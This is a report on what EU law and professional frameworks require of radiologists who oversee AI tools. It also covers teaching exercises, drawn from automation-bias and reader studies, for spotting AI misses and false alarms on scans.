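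## What the law and professional frameworks require

An EU hospital that sends its radiologists on a general AI-literacy course has probably met its current training duty under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and made that duty lighter. Guidance written before then often describes the earlier, stricter rule. A further duty, to have competent people oversee AI, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

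The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, who use them under their own authority. In radiology, the provider is usually the manufacturer and the deployer is usually the hospital. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act also covers organisations outside the EU if people use the AI's output in the EU. It therefore probably applies to a Boston company that runs AI on scans for a hospital in Madrid, but it does not apply to a Boston hospital reading its own patients' scans.

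### Supporting AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act originally required manufacturers and hospitals to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual, but they must still consider what their staff already know, where staff will use the AI, and on whom.

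A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, so a hospital must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) concludes that organisations should document their training but do not have to certify anyone's competence.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Practice at finding AI errors would count as support for literacy under this definition, but so would a lecture, so a hospital that only gives its radiologists an hour's talk on the tools they use has probably complied. A generic talk that ignored the hospital's tools and patients would be harder to defend, because Article 4 requires attention to context.

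### Overseeing a high-risk tool

The Act imposes stricter duties on AI that it classes as high-risk. A medical device is high-risk if it is an AI system or contains one as a safety component, and if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Many radiology tools will meet both conditions.

Article 14 is about human oversight and mainly binds the manufacturer. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires manufacturers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

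- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

The first item resembles the skill of noticing that a model is failing on a group of patients, and the third and fourth concern the output for a single patient. The Act therefore covers both kinds of error detection. A manufacturer has to make both possible but does not have to show that a given radiologist can detect either kind of error.

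The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, so a manufacturer might satisfy it with a warning that has as little effect as the video in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. Under Article 14, manufacturers can also build safeguards into the product or specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out. For example, an image viewer could hide the AI's marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading, or the manufacturer could include that rule in its instructions to the hospital.

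Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also discuss how hard the Act's awareness requirement will be to enforce. Context matters in radiology because the hospital, not the manufacturer, controls how many scans one person reads on a night shift.

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The Omnibus did not change this wording. The Act lists training separately from competence, which suggests that a course certificate alone is not enough. But the Act does not define competence, and Article 26 does not specify how a hospital should establish that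 someone has it.

It is also unclear who counts as an overseer. A hospital might name one radiologist as its AI lead and send that person on a long course, but in practice whoever is reading a scan has the power to override the tool's output. If that power makes someone an overseer, every radiologist who uses the tool must have the necessary competence, and the lead must also be able to monitor the tool across many patients.

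Hospitals must also monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. Hospitals must keep any logs the system generates that are under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for some audits, since a cancer that a screening tool missed may not appear until a year or more later.

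### When the duties begin

Article 4 already applies. For AI in medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date in many summaries of the Omnibus applies to a different group of high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education.

The high-risk duties do not apply to a tool first sold before the 2028 date unless the manufacturer significantly changes its design afterwards. The exemption covers a tool's type and model, so a hospital could buy its first copy in 2029 and still be exempt. Manufacturers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

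Suppose a private clinic and a public hospital both install the same lung-nodule tool in 2027. If its design never changes significantly, the clinic may never have to meet Article 26 for that tool, while the hospital may have to by August 2030. If the manufacturer replaces the underlying model in 2029, both could come under the Act at once. Manufacturers update their software often, so the exemption may not last long, but the amending regulation does not define which updates are significant.

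The rules could change again before 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. It could therefore reduce the manufacturer's duty on automation bias under Article 14, but not the hospital's duty to use competent people under Article 26.

The EU is revising its medical device law. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements duplicated across laws. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană's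 *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Its position is not yet law.

### An audit as proof of competence

In a 2026 opinion paper in the *European Journal of Radiology*, Clemente García-Hidalgo argues that department staff should prove their competence by auditing a deployed model and documenting the result, AuntMinnieEurope reports. García-Hidalgo, who stressed the gap between defining a problem and knowing how to investigate it, would not accept completing a course or giving a presentation as sufficient proof.

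The proposal improves on a certificate by tying the evidence to local patients and producing a document that somebody else can check. An assessor could ask how the radiologist chose the cases, what reference standard they used and whether the numbers support the conclusion.

But an audit tests only one of the two skills. A radiologist who has shown that a haemorrhage tool misses thin subdural bleeds may still overlook the next one on a scan the tool left unmarked. A team may also have done the audit together, with one person doing all the statistics. A department that adopted the proposal would still need to test how each radiologist responds to wrong output on individual scans.

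A sound audit can also be inconclusive when few patients have the disease, as in the earlier example of the portable X-ray machine. An assessor should therefore mark the method and the stated uncertainty, and should not fail someone for finding no fault.

García-Hidalgo also wants departments to monitor their AI continuously, much as health systems monitor drugs after approval. Departments would check for drift, compare groups of patients, report failures openly, and set criteria in advance for suspending a tool. García-Hidalgo bases this on Article 72 of the Act, but that article requires manufacturers to monitor products after sale. The hospital's duty under Article 26 is narrower, because it depends on the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions do not include comparing older and newer scanners, a hospital could probably comply without doing so.

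The report on the paper lists three obstacles to local audits. Many hospitals have no structured database that links AI output to diagnoses and outcomes, so an audit that is easy in a large academic centre may be impossible in a smaller hospital. Few institutions have the statistical expertise to design and interpret audits. Europe also has no agreed standard for what an audit should contain, how often departments should repeat it or who is qualified to approve it.

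The lack of a standard for audits is the most serious obstacle to using them as proof of competence. One department might call its radiologists competent after checking 50 consecutive scans against the original reports, while another might require several hundred scans and independent readers. García-Hidalgo's suggestions include training programmes focused on auditing, a standard way for journals to report AI failures, and shared open-source audit tools connected to the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for exchanging health data. Shared tools would help with the shortage of statisticians, but they can't supply outcome data that a hospital never recorded.

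The Omnibus adds a new Article 4a, which removes a possible legal barrier to bias checks but does not require them. Hospitals may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Other data, including anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and hospitals must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

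### The North American syllabus

In October 2025, four professional societies in the United States published a joint syllabus for people who work with imaging AI, *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025). The societies were the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The syllabus sets out what people should learn according to their role, and one radiologist may have several roles.

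| Role | Areas of competence |
|---|---|
| User | How algorithms behave; effective use; limitations; safe use; giving feedback |
| Purchaser | Assessing the product and supplier; fit with the site; performance before use; monitoring after installation; value |
| Physician collaborator | Defining the use; preparing data; evaluating the model; early clinical testing |
| Developer | Identifying the problem; medical data; evaluating the model and its usefulness; deployment; regulation |

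Kitamura and colleagues say users should recognise that algorithms have "distinctly non-human failure modes", and consider this especially important for reducing automation bias. A radiologist who judges software like a colleague may draw the wrong conclusions from its successes. For example, a colleague who can spot a tiny lung clot is unlikely to miss a broken rib on the same scan, but software that detects only clots won't flag the rib.

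The syllabus also recommends that users learn what purpose the FDA cleared a tool for, and that its performance can fall suddenly after a change in patients, scanners or imaging protocols. They should have a named contact to alert when that happens. They should also know that a heatmap added after a model is built may be less reliable than an explanation from a model designed to be explainable.

Most of what the syllabus expects is knowledge. Kitamura and colleagues use the word "competencies" throughout, but in the main text they expect users to "recognize", "be aware" and "understand", and RSNA's announcement describes the syllabus as setting role-based standards for AI literacy. A radiologist could meet these expectations by reading about the kinds of errors AI makes that a human wouldn't, without ever having caught one.

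The syllabus includes more practical work for the other roles. Purchasers should check whether the patients in a tool's published tests resemble their own, and set up procedures to detect any later loss of accuracy. They should also budget money and staff time for this monitoring. Physician collaborators may have to explain why a model fails and what its errors would mean for patients. Auditors need a similar skill, but the syllabus assigns it to doctors who help develop a model, which most radiologists will never do.

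Kitamura and colleagues state that they have written a syllabus, not a curriculum, and that they neither prescribe nor offer a method of instruction because people may benefit from different presentations of the same material. A small practice and a university hospital can therefore use the same list, but each department still has to choose the cases, the exercises and the standard that radiologists must reach before it can use the syllabus as a training programme.

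### Frameworks for European hospitals

The Modular and Stratified Healthcare AI Literacy Framework (M-SHALF) comes closer to a programme. Palmieri, Declerck and colleagues developed it at a health-data institute in Ghent, Belgium, to help hospitals comply with Article 4, and describe it in *AI literacy in healthcare organisations* (2026). They had noticed that the Commission's collection of AI-literacy practices had no example from a healthcare organisation. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

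All staff start with a core module on what AI is, its risks and the law. They then follow one of three tracks, for healthcare professionals, administrative and legal staff, or technical staff. Clinicians learn to appraise AI recommendations and can then take a module on their own specialty, such as radiology. The framework distinguishes literacy from competency, which it defines as the applied ability to use, evaluate and oversee AI critically.

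Palmieri and colleagues also suggest how a hospital could measure progress. Depending on the role and level, the evidence might be a quiz, a simulation exercise or an audit report. For clinicians, they propose simulated decisions with AI support and records of the times a clinician overrode the AI. Clinicians at an advanced level might evaluate data on a product's performance after sale or help lead reviews of AI incidents.

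The simulations could measure competence well if they included wrong AI output. Records of overrides are less informative. If two radiologists each overrode a tool 20 times in a month, one correctly 18 times and the other only five, their records would look the same unless someone compared the scans with a reference standard. A target for overrides would be worse, because it would reward radiologists for overriding correct output.

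The framework also assigns audits of model performance mainly to technical staff, who would check results across diverse populations. García-Hidalgo would have the clinical department run these audits. An audit probably needs both technical staff, who are more likely to know how to extract the data and calculate the uncertainty, and a radiologist, who is better able to recognise that most of the misses are, for example, old fractures.

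M-SHALF is a proposal that has not yet been validated. Its developers ran a literature search that was not meant to be systematic and found roughly 20 publications, which mostly stressed the need for AI education without specifying competencies. They filled the gaps with expert discussions and local teaching experience, and plan to test the framework in pilot hospitals. They wrote it for the old version of Article 4, and hospitals no longer need anything so detailed to comply. It may still help hospitals prepare for Article 26.

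The European Society of Radiology has also issued recommendations, *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), for policymakers and the profession on how to put the AI Act into effect in medical imaging. Its topics include AI literacy, human oversight, transparency and the duties of deployers. It also predates the Omnibus, so readers should check its account of Article 4 and the deadlines against the amended text.

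The table compares what the legal provisions and proposals expect of people who use AI in clinical work.

| Source | Who is covered | Know or demonstrate? | Local patients | Proof from the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI for the organisation | Neither; the organisation must support literacy | Considered when planning measures | None specified |
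| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee high-risk AI | Know, with the means to intervene | Not mentioned | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People a deployer assigns to oversight | Have competence | Not mentioned | None specified |
| García-Hidalgo | Imaging department staff | Demonstrate | Central | Documented audit of a deployed model |
| Kitamura and colleagues, users | Anyone who uses imaging AI | Mostly know | As a possible cause of failure | None in the main text |
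| Palmieri and colleagues, clinicians | Healthcare professionals | Know, then demonstrate | Mainly in the technical track | Quizzes, simulations, records of overrides |

Of these sources, only García-Hidalgo proposes judging competence by radiologists' work on local patients, and that is one radiologist's opinion. The binding rules leave it to the hospital to prove competence. None of the sources sets a pass mark for finding AI errors, such as the share of a tool's misses that a radiologist should catch.

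### How strict the requirements should be

According to the amending regulation, the EU relaxed Article 4 because legislators concluded that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They also held that AI literacy should be a strategic priority with or without legal sanctions.

Testing radiologists on each AI tool could take considerable time. A department with 40 radiologists and ten tools would need 400 assessments to test everyone on every tool, or 400 hours if each lasted an hour, plus the time to prepare the cases. Each significant software update to a tool would add another 40 assessments. The department could reduce this by testing people only on the tools they use, and by limiting tests after an update to cases on which the old and new versions disagree. A small hospital would have fewer people to test,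 but it might not have enough confirmed AI errors to build a test.

AI tools change quickly, so if the law fixed the content of a test, hospitals might still be teaching the weaknesses of detection software when most of their errors came from AI-drafted reports. Because the evidence on training is also thin, legally requiring a particular course might take up time without protecting patients.

The case for strict rules is that hospitals may not make AI literacy a priority on their own. When the AI and the radiologist make the same error, it stays hidden at first, so a hospital that neglects training sees few immediate consequences. Patients can't correct the problem either, because they can't tell whether the person reading their scan can resist a wrong suggestion from the AI.

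While the Omnibus was before the European Parliament, some members wanted to move medical devices to the part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Health Action International's campaign paper *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued at the time that the devices would then keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations, although they affect diagnosis and treatment. The final regulation moved machinery to that part but left medical devices where they were. The dispute continues in the revision of device law.

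In an opinion piece reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *How can radiology protect patients’ rights in era of AI?*, Hannah van Kolfschooten, a legal researcher at the University of Basel, argues that AI literacy includes understanding and assessing the risks that AI poses to patients, not just technical knowledge. She was writing about the older, stricter version of Article 4, but the amended article still requires hospitals to consider the people on whom they use AI.

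The arguments for light rules are strongest against a uniform literacy requirement. Article 4 covers a hospital's billing clerks as well as its radiologists, and a compulsory standard for all of them would be expensive and prevent few missed diagnoses. The arguments are weaker against asking for proof of competence from the people who decide whether to accept an AI's output on a scan. Manufacturers already rely on those people as a safeguard, and a hospital that can't show the safeguard works doesn't know how well its patients are protected.

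Hospitals need not all use the same test to prove competence. Small hospitals could share test cases and pool their audit data, and a department could start with the tools whose misses do the most harm. The Commission could use its forthcoming guidelines on Article 26 to explain what evidence of competence would be acceptable. It must pay particular attention to smaller enterprises and local public authorities when it writes them.

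## Teaching error detection to students, residents and practising radiologists

A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch AI errors has to give them errors to practise on, but there is little direct evidence on how to do so. No controlled trial in radiology appears to have taught one group to catch AI errors and compared it with a similar untaught group on scans the AI got wrong. The exercises described here are based on experiments with other kinds of automation, the reader studies, and proposals from radiology educators.

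### Warning people about failures and letting them meet one

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Half of them then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other half, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had detected the faults.

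In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups hardly differed, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what they had not learned from the warning. Every radiologist will eventually encounter a first miss, and it does less harm in training than on a patient's scan.

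The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who made the wrong repair had looked up all the information they needed to reject the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory had included wrong diagnoses in the training instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. In radiology, practice at rejecting false marks may therefore do little to improve how readers search unmarked scans, and vice versa.

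Each group had only about a dozen students. They were tested on the same day as the training, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This is compatible with the experiment if experiencing failures makes the bias less frequent without removing it, since nearly a fifth of the better-trained students still overlooked the fault.

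### Reading before the AI output appears

The simplest exercise does not require cases in which the AI was wrong. The learner opens a scan with the AI output hidden, searches it, and records any finding, its location, the recommended next step and their confidence. The software locks these answers and then reveals the AI output. The learner may change an answer but has to point to something on the image that justifies the change. Finally, the learner sees the confirmed diagnosis.

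Wu recommends that trainees interpret the image before seeing the AI's output, so that they can use the AI as a second reader and compare its reasoning with their own. Trainees may also prefer this order. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, found that residents who had tried an AI tool for scoring chest X-rays preferred to see its score after forming their own.

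The exercise trains the complete search, and to a lesser extent the decision to keep or drop an opinion. A department needs scans with a confirmed diagnosis and the stored AI output for each. If its viewer can't hide that output, a teacher can show the images first and the output on a separate slide.

The exercise fails when learners skim the first reading because they know help is coming. A teacher can discourage this by marking the first answer separately. The exercise is also less effective at reducing deference to AI, as the Milan mammography study showed.

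A subtler problem is that learners may keep their answer but become more certain of it because they trust the AI. Some residents did this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, which describes it as possible passive reassurance. Agreement with the AI is some evidence that a reading is right, but not if the learner and the AI have overlooked the same thing. Learners should therefore have to justify a rise in confidence as well as a change of diagnosis.

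### Reading sets that contain errors

In this exercise, the learner reads a series of scans with the AI output displayed as it would be at work. Most outputs are right and some are wrong. For each case, the learner commits to an answer and then immediately sees the diagnosis, whether the AI was right, and where the evidence is on the image. At work, the same feedback might take months or never arrive.

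Case sets that include AI errors let learners practise searching scans the tool has left unmarked and rejecting marks that are wrong. The best cases are scans on which the department's own tool made real errors, because the scores and heatmaps look as they do in practice. A department without enough real errors can invent some, provided they resemble the ways the tool is known to fail.

Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, suggests an exercise for teaching rounds in which residents review head CTs that the hospital's AI has flagged for bleeding and say whether they agree and why. This would be useful practice with false alarms, but it would leave out the bleeds the AI missed. To cover those, the teacher would also have to include scans the AI didn't flag, some with bleeds and many more without.

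The answers also have to be right, which is hard to ensure. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels that came with the images. A radiologist and two residents then graded the images again without seeing those labels. They judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate and found osteoarthritis in five of the 25 originally labelled normal. On the 27 clear images, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

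The three graders often disagreed, so their consensus is not definitive. A teaching set that treats a doubtful case as an AI error may penalise a learner who judged the image well. Cases on which specialists can't agree belong in a separate, unscored discussion of uncertainty.

Learners can also memorise the teaching cases or the pattern of errors without learning to detect errors. They will notice if every fifth AI output is wrong, or if every scan the AI leaves unmarked contains an abnormality, and colleagues will share the answers if the cases never change. Teachers can counter this by varying the number and order of errors and by replacing some cases each year.

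### Sorting the department's own errors by cause

Hodder also proposes that hospitals build libraries of AI misinterpretations to add to their teaching files. In one example, an AI labels scar tissue from an operation as possible pneumonia. The radiologist, who knows about the operation and has seen the earlier scans, recognises the scar. Learners can then discuss what information the radiologist had that the AI lacked.

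Staff build a library of AI errors by comparing AI outputs with final diagnoses, confirming each apparent error and removing the patient's identity. Each entry keeps the images, the output, the diagnosis, the scanner, the software version and the relevant history. Learners work through 20 or 30 entries, write down a likely cause for each and compare their answers in pairs. Together they sort the cases into groups and suggest what a reader should check in each group. The Geneva haemorrhage tool made 154 errors on 2,153 head CTs, so a busy department could fill a library quite quickly if it had the staff to check the outputs.

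Sorting cases from a library of AI errors teaches learners to connect one odd result with a recurring fault. It is poor practice at detection, because learners know that every case contains an error. Once they have discussed a type of error, the teacher should put new examples of it into a set that also includes cases without errors, and have learners find them.

Libraries of AI errors tend to fill with false alarms because radiologists notice them, while misses are added only if someone looks for them. The causes recorded for these errors are also partly guesswork. One learner may attribute a false mark to surgery and another may attribute the same mark to an artefact, and both may be wrong, so the list of causes needs an "unknown" category.

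Error counts can also mislead learners about which machine's scans are more prone to errors. Suppose the library holds ten errors from the portable X-ray machine and five from the fixed one. If the portable machine supplied 1,000 scans and the fixed one 200, the error rates are 1% and 2.5%, so the fixed machine has the higher rate despite having fewer errors. Learners should see the number of scans beside the number of errors. The library should also drop or relabel old cases when the software changes.

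### Predicting where the tool will fail

A radiologist who knows a tool's weaknesses can consider where it might fail before seeing its output. In this exercise, the learner looks at the patient's details and the images, estimates how likely the tool is to be right, and says what kind of mistake it might make. The learner then sees the tool's output and the diagnosis. The exercise needs a short list of the tool's known weaknesses and a mixed set of cases. Some cases must fit a listed weakness even though the tool got them right. Otherwise, learners will come to assume that the tool always fails in such cases.

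Computer scientists have tested this kind of teaching in three experiments. None of them used clinicians or medical images.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, recruited online workers to answer questions about passages of text. The workers could answer themselves or hand the question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. On each of nine teaching questions, a worker in the taught group:

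1. answered the question or handed it over;
2. saw the correct answer and the AI's answer;
3. saw two contrasting examples that marked the edge of the topic;
4. wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

The workers then answered 15 more questions without feedback. Of the 50 taught workers, 25 had worked out the right topics. Most of the others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and some wrote nothing relevant. With a different method that had no contrasting examples, only 14 of 50 found the right topics. Radiology teachers could use contrasting examples by showing each AI error beside a similar scan that the tool got right.

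The workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, and the others scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused the difference, because people who are good at working out rules may also be good at answering questions. The whole taught group scored 58.2, against 57.6 for an untaught group that had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Taught workers did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves, but they also handed the AI more questions that it got wrong. Half of them missed a perfectly regular pattern, and a real tool is less regular, catching some thin bleeds and missing others.

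Two years later, the researchers supplied the rules instead of asking people to find them. In Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, an algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Learners began with a card giving the AI's purpose, its training data, and its accuracy overall and in subgroups. For each rule, they tried an example, received feedback, read the description and browsed similar cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

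One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, the closest any of these experiments came to reading scans. With AI help, people who had this training were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for people who had only read the card. Showing the rules' recommendations beside each photograph, without the training, gave 81.4%, which was not reliably better than the card alone. In the other task, multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, the training made no difference.

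Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why it had failed there. They define two quantities for any group of cases:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

A group is worth teaching when its coverage and error ratio are both high enough. Teaching a group with low coverage prevents few errors, and teaching one with a low error ratio makes people suspicious of output that is usually right. The thresholds depend on the harm at stake, and the researchers accept that a lower error ratio may justify a warning in medicine.

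The study found suitable groups among the multiple-choice questions, but the automatic method for describing them often produced vague or inaccurate rules. Giving a language model the failed questions and asking what they had in common worked better in most comparisons. A department that uses software to look for patterns in its AI errors should therefore have a radiologist check the descriptions before anyone teaches them.

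In radiology, a weakness is worth teaching only if the reader can also act on it before knowing the diagnosis, as the Geneva figures show. Patients bleeding at a single site accounted for about 44 of the tool's 53 misses, a coverage of 83%. The tool found about 99 bleeds in the same group, so the error ratio was 0.44. Both numbers are high, but the pattern is almost useless to a reader with an unmarked scan, who doesn't know whether there is any bleeding, let alone at how many sites. The thin subdural bleeds had a coverage of only 36%, but on every scan a reader can check the membrane folds where most of them lay.

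Stringham and colleagues also think the earlier experiments were wrong to score the final answer, because a person can correctly expect the AI to fail and still not know the answer. They propose scoring whether people can predict the AI's failures instead. After lessons that used the same rules as the failed experiment, 18 of 20 participants improved on this measure. They judged the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and there was no untaught group, so seeing the questions again may explain some of the gain.

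Their predictions also got worse in four of the subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied rules to questions that the rules did not fit. A resident who learns that a tool does badly on portable films could make the same mistake and dismiss its correct alerts on them.

For radiologists, predicting AI failure is a useful but insufficient measure, so a department that scores predictions should also check whether the learner finds the abnormality.

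### Discussing AI errors with colleagues

Many departments could teach AI error detection by adding AI cases to their existing *peer learning* meetings, which mostly deal with human errors and successes. Radiologists voluntarily submit cases that others could learn from, and a colleague presents them anonymously and without blame. RSNA's *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe* reports that 97% of UK hospitals hold such meetings, and that 53% of the more than 1,000 members who answered an American College of Radiology survey use peer learning.

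The presenter can turn each case into a short exercise. The audience sees the images without the AI output and votes anonymously, then sees the output and votes again before the presenter gives the diagnosis. Comparing the votes shows how many people changed their answer after seeing the AI output, and in which direction, which makes it harder for the audience to believe that automation bias affects only other people.

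The meetings are particularly good for spreading knowledge of uncommon errors. If all four misses in the earlier portable X-ray example came up at the meeting, somebody might notice that the scans were from the same machine and ask for an audit.

The teaching material comes from cases that radiologists submit, so the supply depends on their habit of submitting them. At the University of Toronto, radiologists each submit one or two cases a month. A Swiss practice with more than 60 radiologists holds a one-hour online meeting every two months, and each radiologist must submit at least one case a year and attend half the meetings. Either arrangement would work for AI errors if the submission form had a box for the AI output and software version.

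Presenting a dramatic miss can do harm, because people may leave distrusting a tool that is right 94% of the time. The presenter should say how many similar scans the tool has read correctly, if that number is known. Jonathan Smith, a radiologist in Leeds, told RSNA that "good spots" teach as much as discrepancies. For AI, these would include abnormalities that the tool found and the radiologist had overlooked. The number of cases submitted can't serve as an error rate, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

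### Trainees who have always read with AI

All these exercises assume that the learner can interpret the image, but Wu fears that some future radiologists won't be able to. Today's experienced readers learned what disease looks like from thousands of scans, including many they got wrong. A trainee whose AI does the difficult part from the start may never get this practice. Wu calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from *deskilling*, in which people lose an ability they once had. A trainee who never had the skill can't draw on it when the tool fails.

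There is only indirect evidence that reading with AI keeps people inexperienced. Inexperienced readers usually suffer most from wrong AI output, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable and need follow-up. These findings show that inexperience makes AI errors more dangerous, but not that reading with AI prolongs inexperience.

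The best evidence against the worry is a randomised trial in China. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided 12 trainees and 12 junior radiologists into two groups learning to recognise cleft lip and palate on prenatal ultrasound. Each week for four weeks, both groups studied 20 cases and then took a 300-case examination, in which 200 cases were the same every time. One group studied with an AI that labelled the anatomy and suggested a diagnosis, and the other studied the same cases without it.

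| | Studied with AI | Studied without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees: sensitivity on repeated cases, range over four examinations | 67.6–71.8% | 55.2–63.3% |
| Junior radiologists: the same | 85.9–90.3% | 77.5–83.5% |
| Trainees: average accuracy on new cases | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Junior radiologists: the same | 97.1% | 95.8% |

The people who studied with AI did at least as well in every comparison, although the difference on new cases was small and, among the trainees, could be due to chance. If the examinations were unaided, as the design suggests, the AI helped people learn a skill they could then use without it. However, they used the AI as a tutor on a rare condition, for a few dozen cases over a month, which is very different from spending five years with AI that marks nearly every scan. The trial also did not teach anyone to find the AI's errors.

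Zhang and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, three junior radiologists followed it 9.8% of the time on average (range 5.9% to 11.8%). This is encouragingly low compared with the mammography studies, but 5.9% and 11.8% correspond to one and two cases out of 17, so the figures probably rest on very few AI errors.

Savardi and colleagues had eight Italian residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays from 0 to 18. The residents scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI score always displayed. They made smaller errors and agreed with one another more when they had AI. Their errors grew roughly in step with the AI's when it was wrong by two to three points, but stopped growing when it was wrong by more than three.

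The researchers call this resilience to AI errors, and it suggests that residents notice gross mistakes. But the residents' average error on those X-rays was almost three points, above the maximum of two that five expert radiologists had agreed was acceptable. The study also didn't follow residents over time, so it can't show how their unaided skill changes after years of using the tool.

To find out how AI exposure affects residents' unaided reading, researchers would have to follow residents with different amounts of exposure over several years and test them all without AI. Until someone does, regular unaided reading is an easy precaution. Patients can still benefit from the AI, because the resident can commit to a reading first and open the AI output before anyone signs the report. Unaided reading also prepares residents for hospitals without AI and for days when the system is down.

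### A sample programme

No trial has established how many cases learners need or how many of the AI outputs should be wrong. The numbers below are a starting point that a department should adjust as it sees how its own staff perform.

Most of the outputs used in training have to be correct because a working tool is right far more often than it is wrong. At the hypothetical Hospital A, the tool is right on 941 of 1,000 scans and wrong on 59. If training raises the share of wrong outputs that a radiologist rejects from 60% to 90%, the radiologist catches about 18 more errors. If the same training raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 2% to 5%, they make about 28 new mistakes. Some mistakes matter more than others, but a small increase in the share of correct outputs rejected can cancel the benefit of a large improvement in error detection.

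A set in which half the outputs are wrong would encourage this distrust, especially because people remember failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an automated aid's failures affected people's later use of it more than its correct advice did.

A realistic share of errors has the opposite drawback, because at Hospital A's rate a set of 40 scans would contain only two or three errors, nearly all of them false alarms. A share of 15 to 20% is a reasonable compromise, close to the two faults in ten that Bahner and colleagues used. Teachers should tell learners that both errors and disease are more common in the sets than at work, but not how many errors a given set contains.

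| Stage | Cases | Wrong outputs | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student, two sessions | 20 | 4 (20%) | 2 misses, 2 false alarms |
| Resident, six sets a year | 240 | 36 (15%) | 24 misses, 12 false alarms |
| Practising radiologist, new tool | 60 | 9 (15%) | 6 misses, 3 false alarms |
| Practising radiologist, software update | 30 | 5 (17%) | Errors the old version did not make |

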